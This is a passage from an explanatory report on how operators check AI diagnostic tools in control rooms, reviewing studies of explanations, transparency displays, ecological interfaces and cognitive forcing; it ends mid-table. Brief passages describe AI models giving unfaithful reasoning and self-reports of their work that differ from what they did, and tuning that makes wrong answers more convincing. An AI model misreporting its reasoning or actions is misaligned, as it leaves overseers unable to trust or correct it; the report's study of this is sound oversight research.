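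The paper gives each group's overall accuracy and the share of answers it accepted, from which we can work out roughly how it treated right and wrong answers:

| What people had | Average time for a correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 74% | 2.0 |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 81% | 1.9 |
| Explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 40% | 1.8 |

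Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people with the explanation made up for the errors they missed by accepting nearly all the right answers. They were about as good as the others at telling right answers from wrong ones. As with Theta, the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept the tool's answers.

Fok and Weld would expect this, since the people with explanations could read them quickly but couldn't see the article to verify the answers. The explanations may also have been unusually bad, because the researchers had instructed the language model to justify each answer. Even so, it described some of the wrong answers as incorrect. A tool without that instruction might have done so more often.

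People do better when the evidence is easy to check. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 members of the public saw an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and people could click to open two pieces of evidence for each claim in the same window. Almost two thirds opened both pieces for every claim. They used the AI's wrong verdicts 32% of the time if an explanation described its uncertainty, 39% if an explanation justified the verdict, and 36% with no real explanation. These differences were not significant, so the explanations apparently neither helped nor hindered people in catching errors.

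Explanations did change how people worked. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Skipping some of the evidence may have been an efficient use of time, since participants with an explanation made about as many errors as those without. But participants who had doubts could do more research, which an operator facing falling tank pressure may not be able to do.

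Better models don't necessarily write explanations that are easier to check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without seeing the model's justification. They then gave raters the justification and calculated

v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

where each term is the share of answers in one group that raters now judged correctly. Someone who accepts everything scores 0.5, however good the model is, because half of the groups contain only wrong answers.

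Among seven models, the most accurate tended to score lowest, and the drop came mainly from wrong answers. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtle. The raters were mostly other language models, which the researchers had compared with 19 students. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without a justification and 81% with one.

Rewriting the justifications in a different style did not help raters catch errors, but adding new information did. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues compared the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they differed. For factual questions, they added an outside fact-check. A control-room tool could similarly show operators a reading that it did not use in its diagnosis.

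### Length, confidence and the feeling of understanding

Some features of an explanation make it more convincing without making it easier to check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a language model's explanations and estimate the probability that its answers were right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. Newer models are right more often, so people may now overestimate their accuracy by less, but the effect of length is less likely to have changed.

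Training may make the problem worse. Developers tune models towards responses that people prefer, and people tend to prefer detailed ones. Zhu and colleagues followed a small open model through its training, looking at school mathematics problems where raters had accepted a wrong answer before seeing a justification. The justifications led raters to catch 72% of these errors before the tuning and 60% after it.

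People's preferences are also a poor guide to which explanations help them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. Participants preferred reasoning that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also judged correct reasoning to be wrong more often in the formats they preferred. More reasoning isn't necessarily better either. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning overwhelming, and some resorted to checking steps on the web.

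A confident tone has a similar effect. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, phrases such as "without doubt" made people less likely to report errors. The phrases did not change how much people said they trusted the system, so asking users about their trust would not have revealed the problem.

Designers could make the tone match the tool's actual confidence, much as Wickens and colleagues recommended for diagnostic aids. Steyvers and colleagues did this using the probability the model assigned to its answer, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues found no such improvement, and Warren and colleagues found that their explanations of uncertainty confused some participants. A plain warning that confidence is low may work better than a paragraph explaining why, but these experiments didn't compare the two.

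A clear explanation can also leave people with an illusion of understanding, which *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) defines as a belief about one's understanding that doesn't match reality. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes Rozenblit and Keil's classic experiments, in which people felt they knew how bicycles and zips work until they had to explain them in detail. It also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues, in which people felt they understood an AI after reading its explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

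*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measured this gap by giving people explanations of an AI that varied in correctness. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With explanations that were only 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although they were much worse at predicting what the AI would do. Across all conditions, the correlation between people's ratings of their understanding and how well they predicted the AI was at most 0.24, so the ratings accounted for less than 6% of the variation in prediction performance.

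These experiments concern understanding of an AI, but operators can also think they understand a plant when they don't. A simple safeguard is to make a prediction. For example, an operator who has just read that the nitrogen control has failed can predict what the tank pressure will do over the next five minutes, then watch it. An operator who can't make the prediction hasn't understood the explanation, even if it seemed clear.

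### From quiz questions to control rooms

None of these experiments involved control-room operators. Kim, Irons, Warren, Vasconcelos, Steyvers, Park and their colleagues recruited members of the public online for tasks involving trivia, fact-checking, mazes and moral judgements. The participants had little knowledge to check the answers against, and at worst they lost a small bonus.

Explanations generally make people readier to accept an answer, and this probably applies to operators to some extent, because expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking language models' answers in food science, cites a study by Li and colleagues in which experts in knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as a network) sometimes trusted wrong answers too much when helpful-looking diagrams came with them. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine on the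 advice of a checklist were also experts.

The effects would probably differ in size for operators, but it's hard to say whether they would be larger or smaller. Unlike participants who are new to a subject, operators know their plant, so they may see at once that an explanation is physically impossible. They also have live instruments, which are better evidence than a web link. The stakes are much higher, and in the maze experiments even 50 cents made people more careful. On the other hand, between a fifth and a half of the answers participants saw were wrong. An operator whose tool has been right for months has less reason to read its explanations critically, and may have to read them while several alarms are sounding.

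The maze result is perhaps the safest to apply, since it depends more on effort than on knowledge. A plant explanation that names one decisive reading and shows it alongside should be easier to check than three paragraphs of reasoning. But even an easy check can fail, as it did for the AutoCAMS students who looked at the critical readings without taking them in.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

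Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues note that users, and even developers, find faithfulness extremely difficult to judge. A language model can produce a convincing justification for almost any answer, which is how researchers created the explanations of wrong answers in several of the experiments above.

The newest evidence shows that written reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is right. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on school mathematics problems and checked every step of the reasoning. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. A model may do useful work that it doesn't write down, so this result doesn't directly test whether the written reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer. The researchers also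 trained these models themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often current commercial models do the same. They cite work from 2025 which found that a model's reasoning may leave out things that strongly influenced its answer.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the person can verify the answer. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and justify it afterwards. The justification is unfaithful, but if it is a sound proof, it still shows that the conclusion is right.

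The same applies to the model that was swayed by last week's shift log. Suppose it explains that if the automatic control has failed, switching to manual should restore the flow. The model may not have used this reasoning, but the operator can still try the switch, and the result depends only on the plant.

The faithfulness of explanations matters more over many decisions. An operator who knew that the tool relied on the shift log would be suspicious whenever its diagnosis repeated a recent entry. If the tool's explanations always cite instrument readings instead, the operator can catch individual errors by checking those readings but may never learn what the errors have in common.

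## Which displays let operators check the system for themselves?

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off excess pressure and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and part of the reactor core melted. The President's Commission on the accident reported that the plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. But the control room still had no indicator for the valve's actual position. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *three mile island incident summary 28 mar 79* lists the missing indicator among the root causes.

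Operators can check guidance only against evidence that reaches them from the machine by a separate path, meaning that no single fault would make both the guidance and the evidence wrong in the same way. A second screen that repeats a signal from the same sensor adds nothing. In the gas turbine shutdown of October 2025, the controls had both a commanded and a measured position for the bleed valve, so the mismatch was plain. At Three Mile Island, a valve's indicator light showed operators only the command.

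The operators had other evidence that the valve was open. The drain pipe below it reached 285 °F (141 °C), and one of their procedures gave 200 °F as the sign of an open valve. But the pipe had been running at about 198 °F because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor put the high reading down to heat left over from the valve's opening. The reactor's pressure was also falling, but the water level in the tank that regulates the pressure was rising. The operators took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, when steam bubbles were actually pushing water out of the reactor and into the tank. Each reading had a harmless explanation, and the operators also faced more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes. A useful display therefore has to give operators separate evidence and make that evidence easy to interpret.

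### Showing what the automation is doing

Transparency means showing operators what the automation is doing, why, and what effect to expect. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested transparency with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator.

The first two experiments concerned automation, such as controllers, protection systems and interlocks, that acts on individual parts of the plant. An interlock blocks an action until certain conditions hold. For example, it might keep a pump from starting until a valve opens. A conventional display might show only that the pump is off, while a transparent one could show the reason next to the pump.

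In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) report that crews using the transparent displays responded faster to disturbances, detected more process deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. Spoken messages about equipment failures also raised the crews' ratings of their own situation awareness, but only if the messages explained why the equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

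In the third experiment, the automation carried out the procedures for starting up the whole plant from cold, while the crews supervised and stepped in when necessary. With low transparency, crews had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings. With high transparency, they also had separate displays of the automation's current step, past actions and upcoming actions. These displays had no clear benefit for performance, situation awareness or workload. With them, crews detected fewer deviations and did less to verify information about the system.

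One plausible reason is that the automation's displays drew the crews' attention away from the plant. A list of steps may also have the same weakness as the light at Three Mile Island, since it can show that the automation has ordered a valve to open without showing whether the valve opened.

We can't tell from the experiments whether the kind of automation or the position of the information made the difference, because both changed. In the first two, some information appeared beside the component it concerned, whereas in the third it was on separate displays. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in assuming that transparency helps with automation that acts as an agent. The same caution seems sensible for AI tools that diagnose and advise, which are more like the start-up automation than like an interlock.

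### Goals, reasons and projected outcomes

Many designers decide what to show by following the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues developed for military use. It has three levels, and a display usually adds each to the one before. Level 1 is the tool's goal, which at the formaldehyde plant might be to restore the tank pressure. Level 2 is its reasoning, for example that the nitrogen flow is low although the automatic control is on. Level 3 is its prediction, often with an indication of uncertainty. At the plant, it might be that switching to manual should restore the pressure within three minutes.

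The levels correspond roughly to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but they describe the operator's knowledge of the tool, not of the plant. An operator could know all three and still be wrong about the plant, because a stuck flow meter would make the tool wrong at every level. The third level still helps with checking, because the operator can watch whether the pressure does come back.

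Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe consider the evidence for the model weak in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020). Designers have put different information at the same level, so experiments that were supposed to test the same thing tested different things. Task performance and trust sometimes improved as the model predicts, but the effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Many of the experiments also lacked a comparison with no transparency, which would have tested the model more thoroughly.

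The wider evidence on transparency is somewhat better. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, eight of them based on the SAT model, and found that transparency tended to improve performance and situation awareness when people supervised automation or responded to its proposals. Only two experiments found that it increased workload. But the results varied widely, nine of the experiments were military, and twelve used people with no expertise in the task. Skraaning and Jamieson's work was the only nuclear research in the review.

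It also matters whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice or merely accepted more advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions. A tool recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. A map showed conditions along each route, such as rain, and the more transparent version of the tool showed which conditions it had taken into account. If the tool had overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from its calculation, so students could find the error by comparing the calculation with the map.

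With the transparent version, students accepted more of the right recommendations but did not reject more of the wrong ones. They were better overall at telling right from wrong advice, as measured by d′, and they decided faster. Telling them whether the tool was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not help overall. When the stated confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice.

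Woods proposed tools that inform operators and leave the conclusion to them, which might lead people to examine the information more carefully. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 142 students and a similar task. Students correctly judged whether the tool's information was accurate 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89%, even though about one recommendation in six was wrong.

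Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the extra information improved choices only when a recommendation came with it. That conclusion is uncertain because their direct test of whether the benefit depended on the recommendation was not significant. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that leaving out recommendations helps people choose better while they are using the tool. The experiment also can't show which version would preserve students' ability to choose alone, because they completed all the missions in one session with the tool present.

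Telling people in advance how a tool works may also help. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship with an aid that was right about seven times in eight. The researchers had changed the aid to take the collision rules into account, and they told the students that it did. These students followed its advice more often and kept a safer distance from other ships than students in an earlier study, but the improved advice may have been responsible, rather than the explanation. Operators could also choose how much they see, but *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that this made people no more accurate than a fixed setting.

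*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports an ongoing study in which air traffic controllers thought aloud while they watched two AI agents direct simulated traffic. For any aircraft, the display marked which others the agent considered relevant, meaning those that could come too close. In one case, the simpler agent treated a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers saw that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that the agent was too cautious.

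The controllers could catch this because they had their own view of the traffic and judged for themselves which aircraft mattered. The marks gave them something specific to compare with that judgement. The more advanced agent displayed a complete plan for every aircraft, which the controllers valued but found "a lot to interpret". These findings are preliminary and come from observation, and the study did not measure how many errors the controllers caught or missed. The findings also depend on the controllers' existing skill. A newcomer might have concluded from the same marks that the slower aircraft was a hazard.

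### A system that pilots were not meant to notice

Skraaning and colleagues point out that "transparent" has the opposite meaning in some fields, where automation is transparent if users can work as though it weren't there. Their main example of the dangers of this kind of transparency is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing wanted the plane to handle like the older models so that airlines wouldn't have to retrain their pilots extensively. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. Boeing treated MCAS as a fail-safe function that pilots would never need to think about, and left it out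 of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving from older 737s.

In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and the crews fought a system they had almost no means of understanding. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS only after the first crash. If so, knowing MCAS existed was not enough to prevent the second crash.

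A message that MCAS was lowering the nose because of a high angle of attack would have repeated the sensor's false reading, but the pilots would have learned from it which system was moving the aircraft and which sensor to doubt. They could then have compared that sensor with a second one. Showing operators what automation is doing and why can help them even when the automation is relying on false information, as long as they have another source to check it against.

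Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that all automation should be visible, since displays that showed everything would overload operators. Electronic stability control in cars brakes individual wheels without asking the driver, and it saves thousands of lives a year. One difference from MCAS is that a driver whose stability control fails usually still has an ordinary car, whereas the pilots had to recognise and counteract what MCAS was doing. Hidden automation seems reasonable where nobody will have to diagnose its failures, but designers can misjudge whether anyone will, as Boeing did.

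### Drawing the physics

An ecological interface puts the physical laws and limits of the system on the screen, so that a fault is visible as a broken relationship. It is easiest to see how this works with the leaking tank from Bainbridge's argument, where a controller hides the leak by letting in more water. The relevant law is the conservation of mass:

flow in − flow out = rate at which the mass in the tank changes

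The designer first has to find a measurement for each part of the equation. Suppose the tank holds water and its base has an area of 2 square metres. The meters show 50 kg a minute flowing in and 40 kg flowing out, so the tank should gain 10 kg, or 10 litres, a minute. That would raise the level by 5 mm a minute, or 30 cm an hour, but the level is steady.

A conventional display might give all three readings, each within its normal range, and leave the operator to do the subtraction. To show how they relate, the designer can draw the inflow as a horizontal bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, on the same scale, and join the ends of the bars with a line. If the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should hold. If more water enters than leaves, the line leans, and its angle shows how fast the level should rise. A marker beside the tank shows how fast the level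 is actually rising. In this example, the line leans but the marker stays at zero, so 10 kg a minute is unaccounted for.

The broken balance shows that something is wrong but not what. There may be a leak, or one of the flow meters may be faulty. An energy balance can narrow this down. Say that a heater warms the incoming water from 20 °C to 60 °C and keeps the tank at that temperature. Ignoring heat lost through the walls, the power it needs in kilowatts is

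power = (flow in ÷ 60) × 4.18 × 40

where the flow is in kg a minute, 4.18 is the energy in kilojoules that warms 1 kg of water by 1 degree, and 40 is the rise in temperature. The heater's electricity meter has a separate path from the flow meters, so the operator can use it to test them.

| Possible cause | Real flow in (kg/min) | Heater power | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank is leaking 10 kg a minute | 50 | 139 kW | Water in the drain under the tank |
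| The inflow meter reads 10 too high | 40 | 111 kW | The water supply's own meter shows 40 |
| The outflow meter reads 10 too low | 50 | 139 kW | The next tank receives 50 kg a minute |

If the heater is drawing 111 kW, there is no leak. If it is drawing 139 kW, the inflow meter is right and the operator still has to tell two possible causes apart.

PRO-AID, the diagnostic program at Argonne, does much the same arithmetic, but an operator who receives only its diagnosis doesn't see the balance. A balance on the screen can also reveal faults that nobody anticipated, because a cracked weld, a valve left open after maintenance and a hole would all make the totals disagree in the same way.

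However, a balance's sensitivity depends on its instruments. If each flow meter may be off by 2%, the inflow reading could be wrong by 1 kg a minute and the outflow reading by 0.8 kg, so a leak of less than about 1.8 kg a minute could be mistaken for measurement error. A balance also needs a meter on every important flow. Many faults, such as a worn bearing, barely affect mass or energy at first.

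### Ecological displays in a nuclear simulator

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (2008), Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested ecological displays with six licensed crews at Halden, using a simulator of the boiling water reactor that the crews ran at work. The displays covered only the turbine side, which turns the reactor's steam into electricity and returns the condensed water, so they analysed only the turbine operators' performance.

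The researchers compared the ecological displays with two others based on diagrams of the plant's pipes and equipment. One reproduced the plant's original panels on a screen, and the other added small trend graphs and some graphics. Each operator used all three types of display, after about seven hours of training. In half the scenarios, the plant's procedures covered the faults. The other half involved faults nobody had anticipated, so the operators had to reason for themselves. An expert on the process gave the operators points for actions that specialists had defined beforehand as good performance.

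The ecological displays gave operators a marked advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios with unanticipated faults. They made little difference when operators were detecting faults that the procedures covered, or after the first alarm in either kind of scenario. The result after the first alarm was surprising for unanticipated faults, because the theory behind ecological displays predicts that they help people solve unfamiliar problems as well as notice them. Perhaps the alarms, which were the same with every display, showed operators where to look and so removed most of the advantage.

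The pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it comes from six operators who each faced only one unanticipated scenario with each type of display. The expert could presumably see which display was in use. The scores were adjusted for workload and measured whether operators did the right things rather than what they understood. Burns and colleagues separately analysed situation awareness in the same experiment. The test did use working operators and a realistic plant, and Lau and colleagues cite similar benefits in an earlier simulator test with professional petrochemical operators.

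The result matters for AI tools because the ecological displays helped most where a diagnostic tool with a fixed list of faults is weakest. An operator might use the tool for familiar faults and notice from a broken balance that something isn't on its list. The experiment didn't include such a tool, so it can't show whether operators who relied on one would still watch the balance. It also didn't test whether operators learned more about the plant. Bainbridge's worry that a very clear display might teach people little applies here too, although an operator still has to work out what broke the balance.

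### Linking each statement to its evidence

Designers can also let operators trace guidance back to the instruments. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a display show at least the data the automation is analysing, its methods and its confidence in the result. For a tool that writes in plain language, this means linking each sentence to particular instrument readings.

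If a tool reports that the primary nitrogen supply at the formaldehyde plant has failed, the operator needs to know which flow meter the tool read, what it showed and when. The time matters because a low flow at 14:03 and a normal pressure at 13:55 don't contradict each other. The operator also needs the trend, since a sudden drop in flow suggests different causes from a decline over a week. The link to each value should also show whether it is a measurement, a command or a calculation. Without that label, a link from "the relief valve is closed" to the light at Three Mile Island, which showed only the command to close, would have looked like good evidence.

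Summaries can hide brief interruptions. IndustryAssetEQA, for instance, can cite a stored summary of a machine's readings over 24 hours, but if a steady flow of 5 cubic metres an hour stops for ten minutes, the daily average falls only to 4.97. A link should therefore open the original readings. A small graph beside the sentence would be better still, since most people in the experiment with Theta never opened the links to its sources.

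Ordinary software should create the links from a record of what the tool retrieved. If the language model writes them itself, it may cite a reading that it never used. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes more generally that an AI agent's account of its work is another output from the same source as the behaviour it describes. An activity log kept by separate software is better evidence of what the agent did.

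Good links to the source data let an operator catch a misquoted number, a reading from the wrong pump or from yesterday, or a conclusion that goes far beyond the evidence. They don't reveal a faulty sensor. If the flow meter is stuck at a low value, an operator who follows the link sees the same low value the tool used, on a convincing graph, and confirms only that the tool copied the reading correctly.

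Some invented figures show how much more a separate reading is worth. Suppose that when this meter reads low, the nitrogen has really stopped 90% of the time and the meter is stuck the other 10%. Looking at the meter again leaves these odds where they were. Now suppose that the tank pressure is visibly falling in 95% of real stoppages but only 5% of the cases with a stuck meter. If the operator looks at the pressure and it is falling, the probability of a real stoppage rises to

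(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05) = 99%

If the pressure is steady, the probability drops to 32%, and a stuck meter becomes the better explanation.

This is the advantage of showing operators a reading that the tool did not use. But better tools will tend to use every relevant reading, which leaves operators fewer readings to check the tool against. They may then have to rely on test actions, gauges out in the plant and people who can go and look at the equipment.

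### When the indicators are false

In some failures, many indicators are wrong at once. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility and came to light in 2010, made the control room's displays falsely show normal operation. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, ran a pilot experiment at Idaho National Laboratory to see how operators would cope with similarly false displays. Two licensed operators worked as a crew in a full-scope simulator. They faced two kinds of accident in which the reactor lost cooling water, one caused by a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. They faced each accident once with true indicators and twice with indicators that falsely showed normal conditions. Other malfunctions in between made the accidents harder to anticipate.

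The core had enough cooling in every scenario, although the researchers had expected the false indicators to make it harder to keep the plant safe. The operators relied heavily on alarms and written procedures, and the plant's protection systems took some actions automatically. Ratings of workload and performance did not differ significantly between true and false indicators.

The operators noticed that some indicators did not respond correctly to their control actions. They remarked that something was wrong with the indicators and joked about a cyber-attack, and one scenario reminded them of Three Mile Island. Their actions had tested the display, much as switching the nitrogen control to manual would test a diagnosis. But they did not investigate the cause very far, explaining that their job in an emergency is to follow the procedures and stabilise the plant, and that diagnosis comes afterwards.

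The experiment tested only one crew, so it can't show that false indicators are harmless. The operators always saw the version with true indicators first, while they were still learning to use the simulator, which probably made that version seem harder. With the false indicators, they also still had some usable alarms and working automatic protection, which a more thorough attack might take away.

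The simulation also lacked a source of evidence that operators normally have. The operators told the researchers that a real crew would be larger, and suggested that future simulations include someone playing an operator out in the plant who could report on conditions there. That person can see water on the floor or feel the heat from a pipe, so false signals on the control room's screens would not affect what they find.

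## Which ways of working keep operators reasoning about the system?

A good display gives operators the evidence to check a tool's guidance, but whether they use that evidence depends partly on how they and the tool divide the work. The tool can describe the plant's condition or recommend an action, either before or after the operator has thought about the problem. Researchers have mostly tested these arrangements one at a time, on very different tasks, so we can't rank them precisely.

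### Describing the state or recommending an action

When ice builds up on an aircraft, the pilot needs to know whether it is affecting the wings or the tailplane, because the two call for different responses. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two decision aids with 27 pilots who flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a "status display" that identified the type of icing, and nine had a "command display" that also recommended a response.

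Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots using either one did worse than pilots with no aid. The loss was particularly large with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Manzey and colleagues explain that pilots mostly went wrong by following the aid even though it contradicted the aircraft motion they could feel.

A wrong diagnosis is misleading on either display. But a pilot with a status display still has to choose the response, and may notice while choosing that the diagnosis doesn't fit. Choosing the response takes time, and the pilot has to know the right one for each type of icing.

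Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That condition seems too strict. Suppose that pilots respond correctly 90% of the time with a status display and 95% with a command display when the guidance is correct, but 50% and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Pilots would then respond correctly more often with the command display as long as the aid is wrong less than about 14% of the time. A designer might still prefer the status display if the errors it prevents are the ones that cause crashes.

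Other experiments give mixed support. Manzey and colleagues cite work by Rovira and colleagues on military decisions, in which wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended a single best option. But they also cite an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses when it would act by itself unless they vetoed it, although the fixed period for a veto also changed the time pressure. In AutoCAMS, students followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often whether or not the aid recommended actions.

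### Planning before the computer does

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested what happens when people see the computer's plan early. Thirty airline pilots were asked to reroute flights around storms. All could draw a route on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Ten pilots had only this tool. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten saw the computer's suggestion at the start.

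In one case, the computer suggested a poor route between two severe storms in Texas because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who had to draw their own routes chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion and four of the ten who saw one immediately. With groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3).

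Another case gives clearer evidence that the computer's plan influenced pilots. In each group that could get a suggested route, nine of the ten pilots flew it. Of the ten pilots who drew their own, two flew that same route and six stayed further from the storm. All of these routes were acceptable, but the pilots' comments help to explain the difference. Those who drew their own route one leg at a time had to zoom in on the point where it turned close to the forecast storm, and this led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

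Some of the pilots who accepted the poor route in Texas had first explored alternatives. Nine of the ten who saw the suggestion immediately also worked out a very different route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them rejected the western alternative because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, then went back to the computer's route without considering how the storms beside it might grow. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Someone who explores alternatives may still treat the computer's plan as the default.

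Pilots who planned alone also chose some inefficient routes. In a third case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three pilots in this group hadn't looked at the wind map. In the Texas case, one pilot went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than necessary. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could instead offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They warn that pilots might then not consider routes the computer left out.

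### Committing to a judgement first

Designers can also make people think before accepting the tool's answer, a technique researchers call cognitive forcing. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe four versions in *Towards the New XAI*. People may have to request the recommendation, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. In the fourth version, they see the AI's explanation but never its answer. In a control room, the third version would require the operator to name a likely cause before the tool displayed its diagnosis.

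Buçinca and colleagues tested designs of this kind in 2021. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that those designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary recommendations and explanations, but did not improve performance. Le and colleagues add that such designs can take more time and lower people's trust in the system.

An invented example shows why overall performance might not improve. Suppose a tool diagnoses 90 of 100 alarms correctly, an operator working alone would get 80 right, and their errors are unrelated. The operator's first answers will conflict with at least 8 of the tool's 10 wrong diagnoses, which is a useful warning, but also with 18 of its 90 right ones. The operator therefore has to settle at least 26 disagreements to catch 8 errors. Always accepting the tool's diagnosis would still give 90 correct answers, the same as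 the tool alone, while always keeping the first answer would give only 80.

Experts may stick with their first answer too often. Le and colleagues cite studies of radiologists who used AI advice less after judging the X-rays themselves, even though the AI was more accurate. So operators need a quick way to settle a disagreement with the tool, such as checking a reading that would differ between the two diagnoses. On a busy shift, they might also learn to enter any plausible cause just to see the tool's answer.

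### Letting the tool object

With a critiquing system, the operator solves the problem and the software points out possible mistakes. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, says these systems take the problem and the user's partial or final solution and produce a critique. The software can work with limited knowledge. For example, software that can't diagnose a pump may still contain the rule that a faulty flow meter doesn't change the pump's pressure, which is enough to flag a diagnosis that blames the meter for a pressure change.

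Some of the best evidence comes from *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which reports a pilot study of 32 certified medical technologists using software to identify antibodies in patients' blood. The study appears to date from the 1990s, although the journal put it online much later. One version of the software completed parts of the analysis when asked, and the other monitored technologists as they did the analysis themselves and critiqued their work. The technologists made 29% more errors with the version that did parts of the analysis for them.

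That comparison alone can't show whether critiquing was better than no help. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, the same researchers compared technologists who used a critiquing system with others who had no decision support. Those with the system misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases, so critiquing seems to have reduced errors while leaving people to do the reasoning.

The method saves little time, because the person still does all the work. Operators would have to enter their diagnosis or planned action in a form the software can use, which may be awkward while alarms are sounding. Their system may also get worse while they reconsider their answer, unlike a blood sample that a technologist is examining.

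A more serious problem is that a critiquing system stays silent both when the operator is right and when it has no rule that covers the operator's mistake. An operator who takes silence for approval could become overconfident in a wrong diagnosis, much as the AutoCAMS students missed faults when the alarm stayed silent. The system could reduce this risk by listing what it checked. A message such as "No conflict with pump pressure or motor current; vibration not checked" would give the operator much more information than a green tick.

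### Evidence for and against several explanations

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed another approach, "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user chooses an explanation to consider, and the tool provides the evidence for and against it. The tool may also suggest possible explanations or rule out unlikely ones, but it need not recommend one.

Le, Miller and colleagues tested this with 302 members of the public. Participants judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, and a statistical model gave the wrong answer for half of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the answer, which is the fourth version of cognitive forcing. A third saw evidence about all three price ranges, also without the answer. The table shows how often each group agreed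 with the model, and the d′ calculated from these averages.

| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
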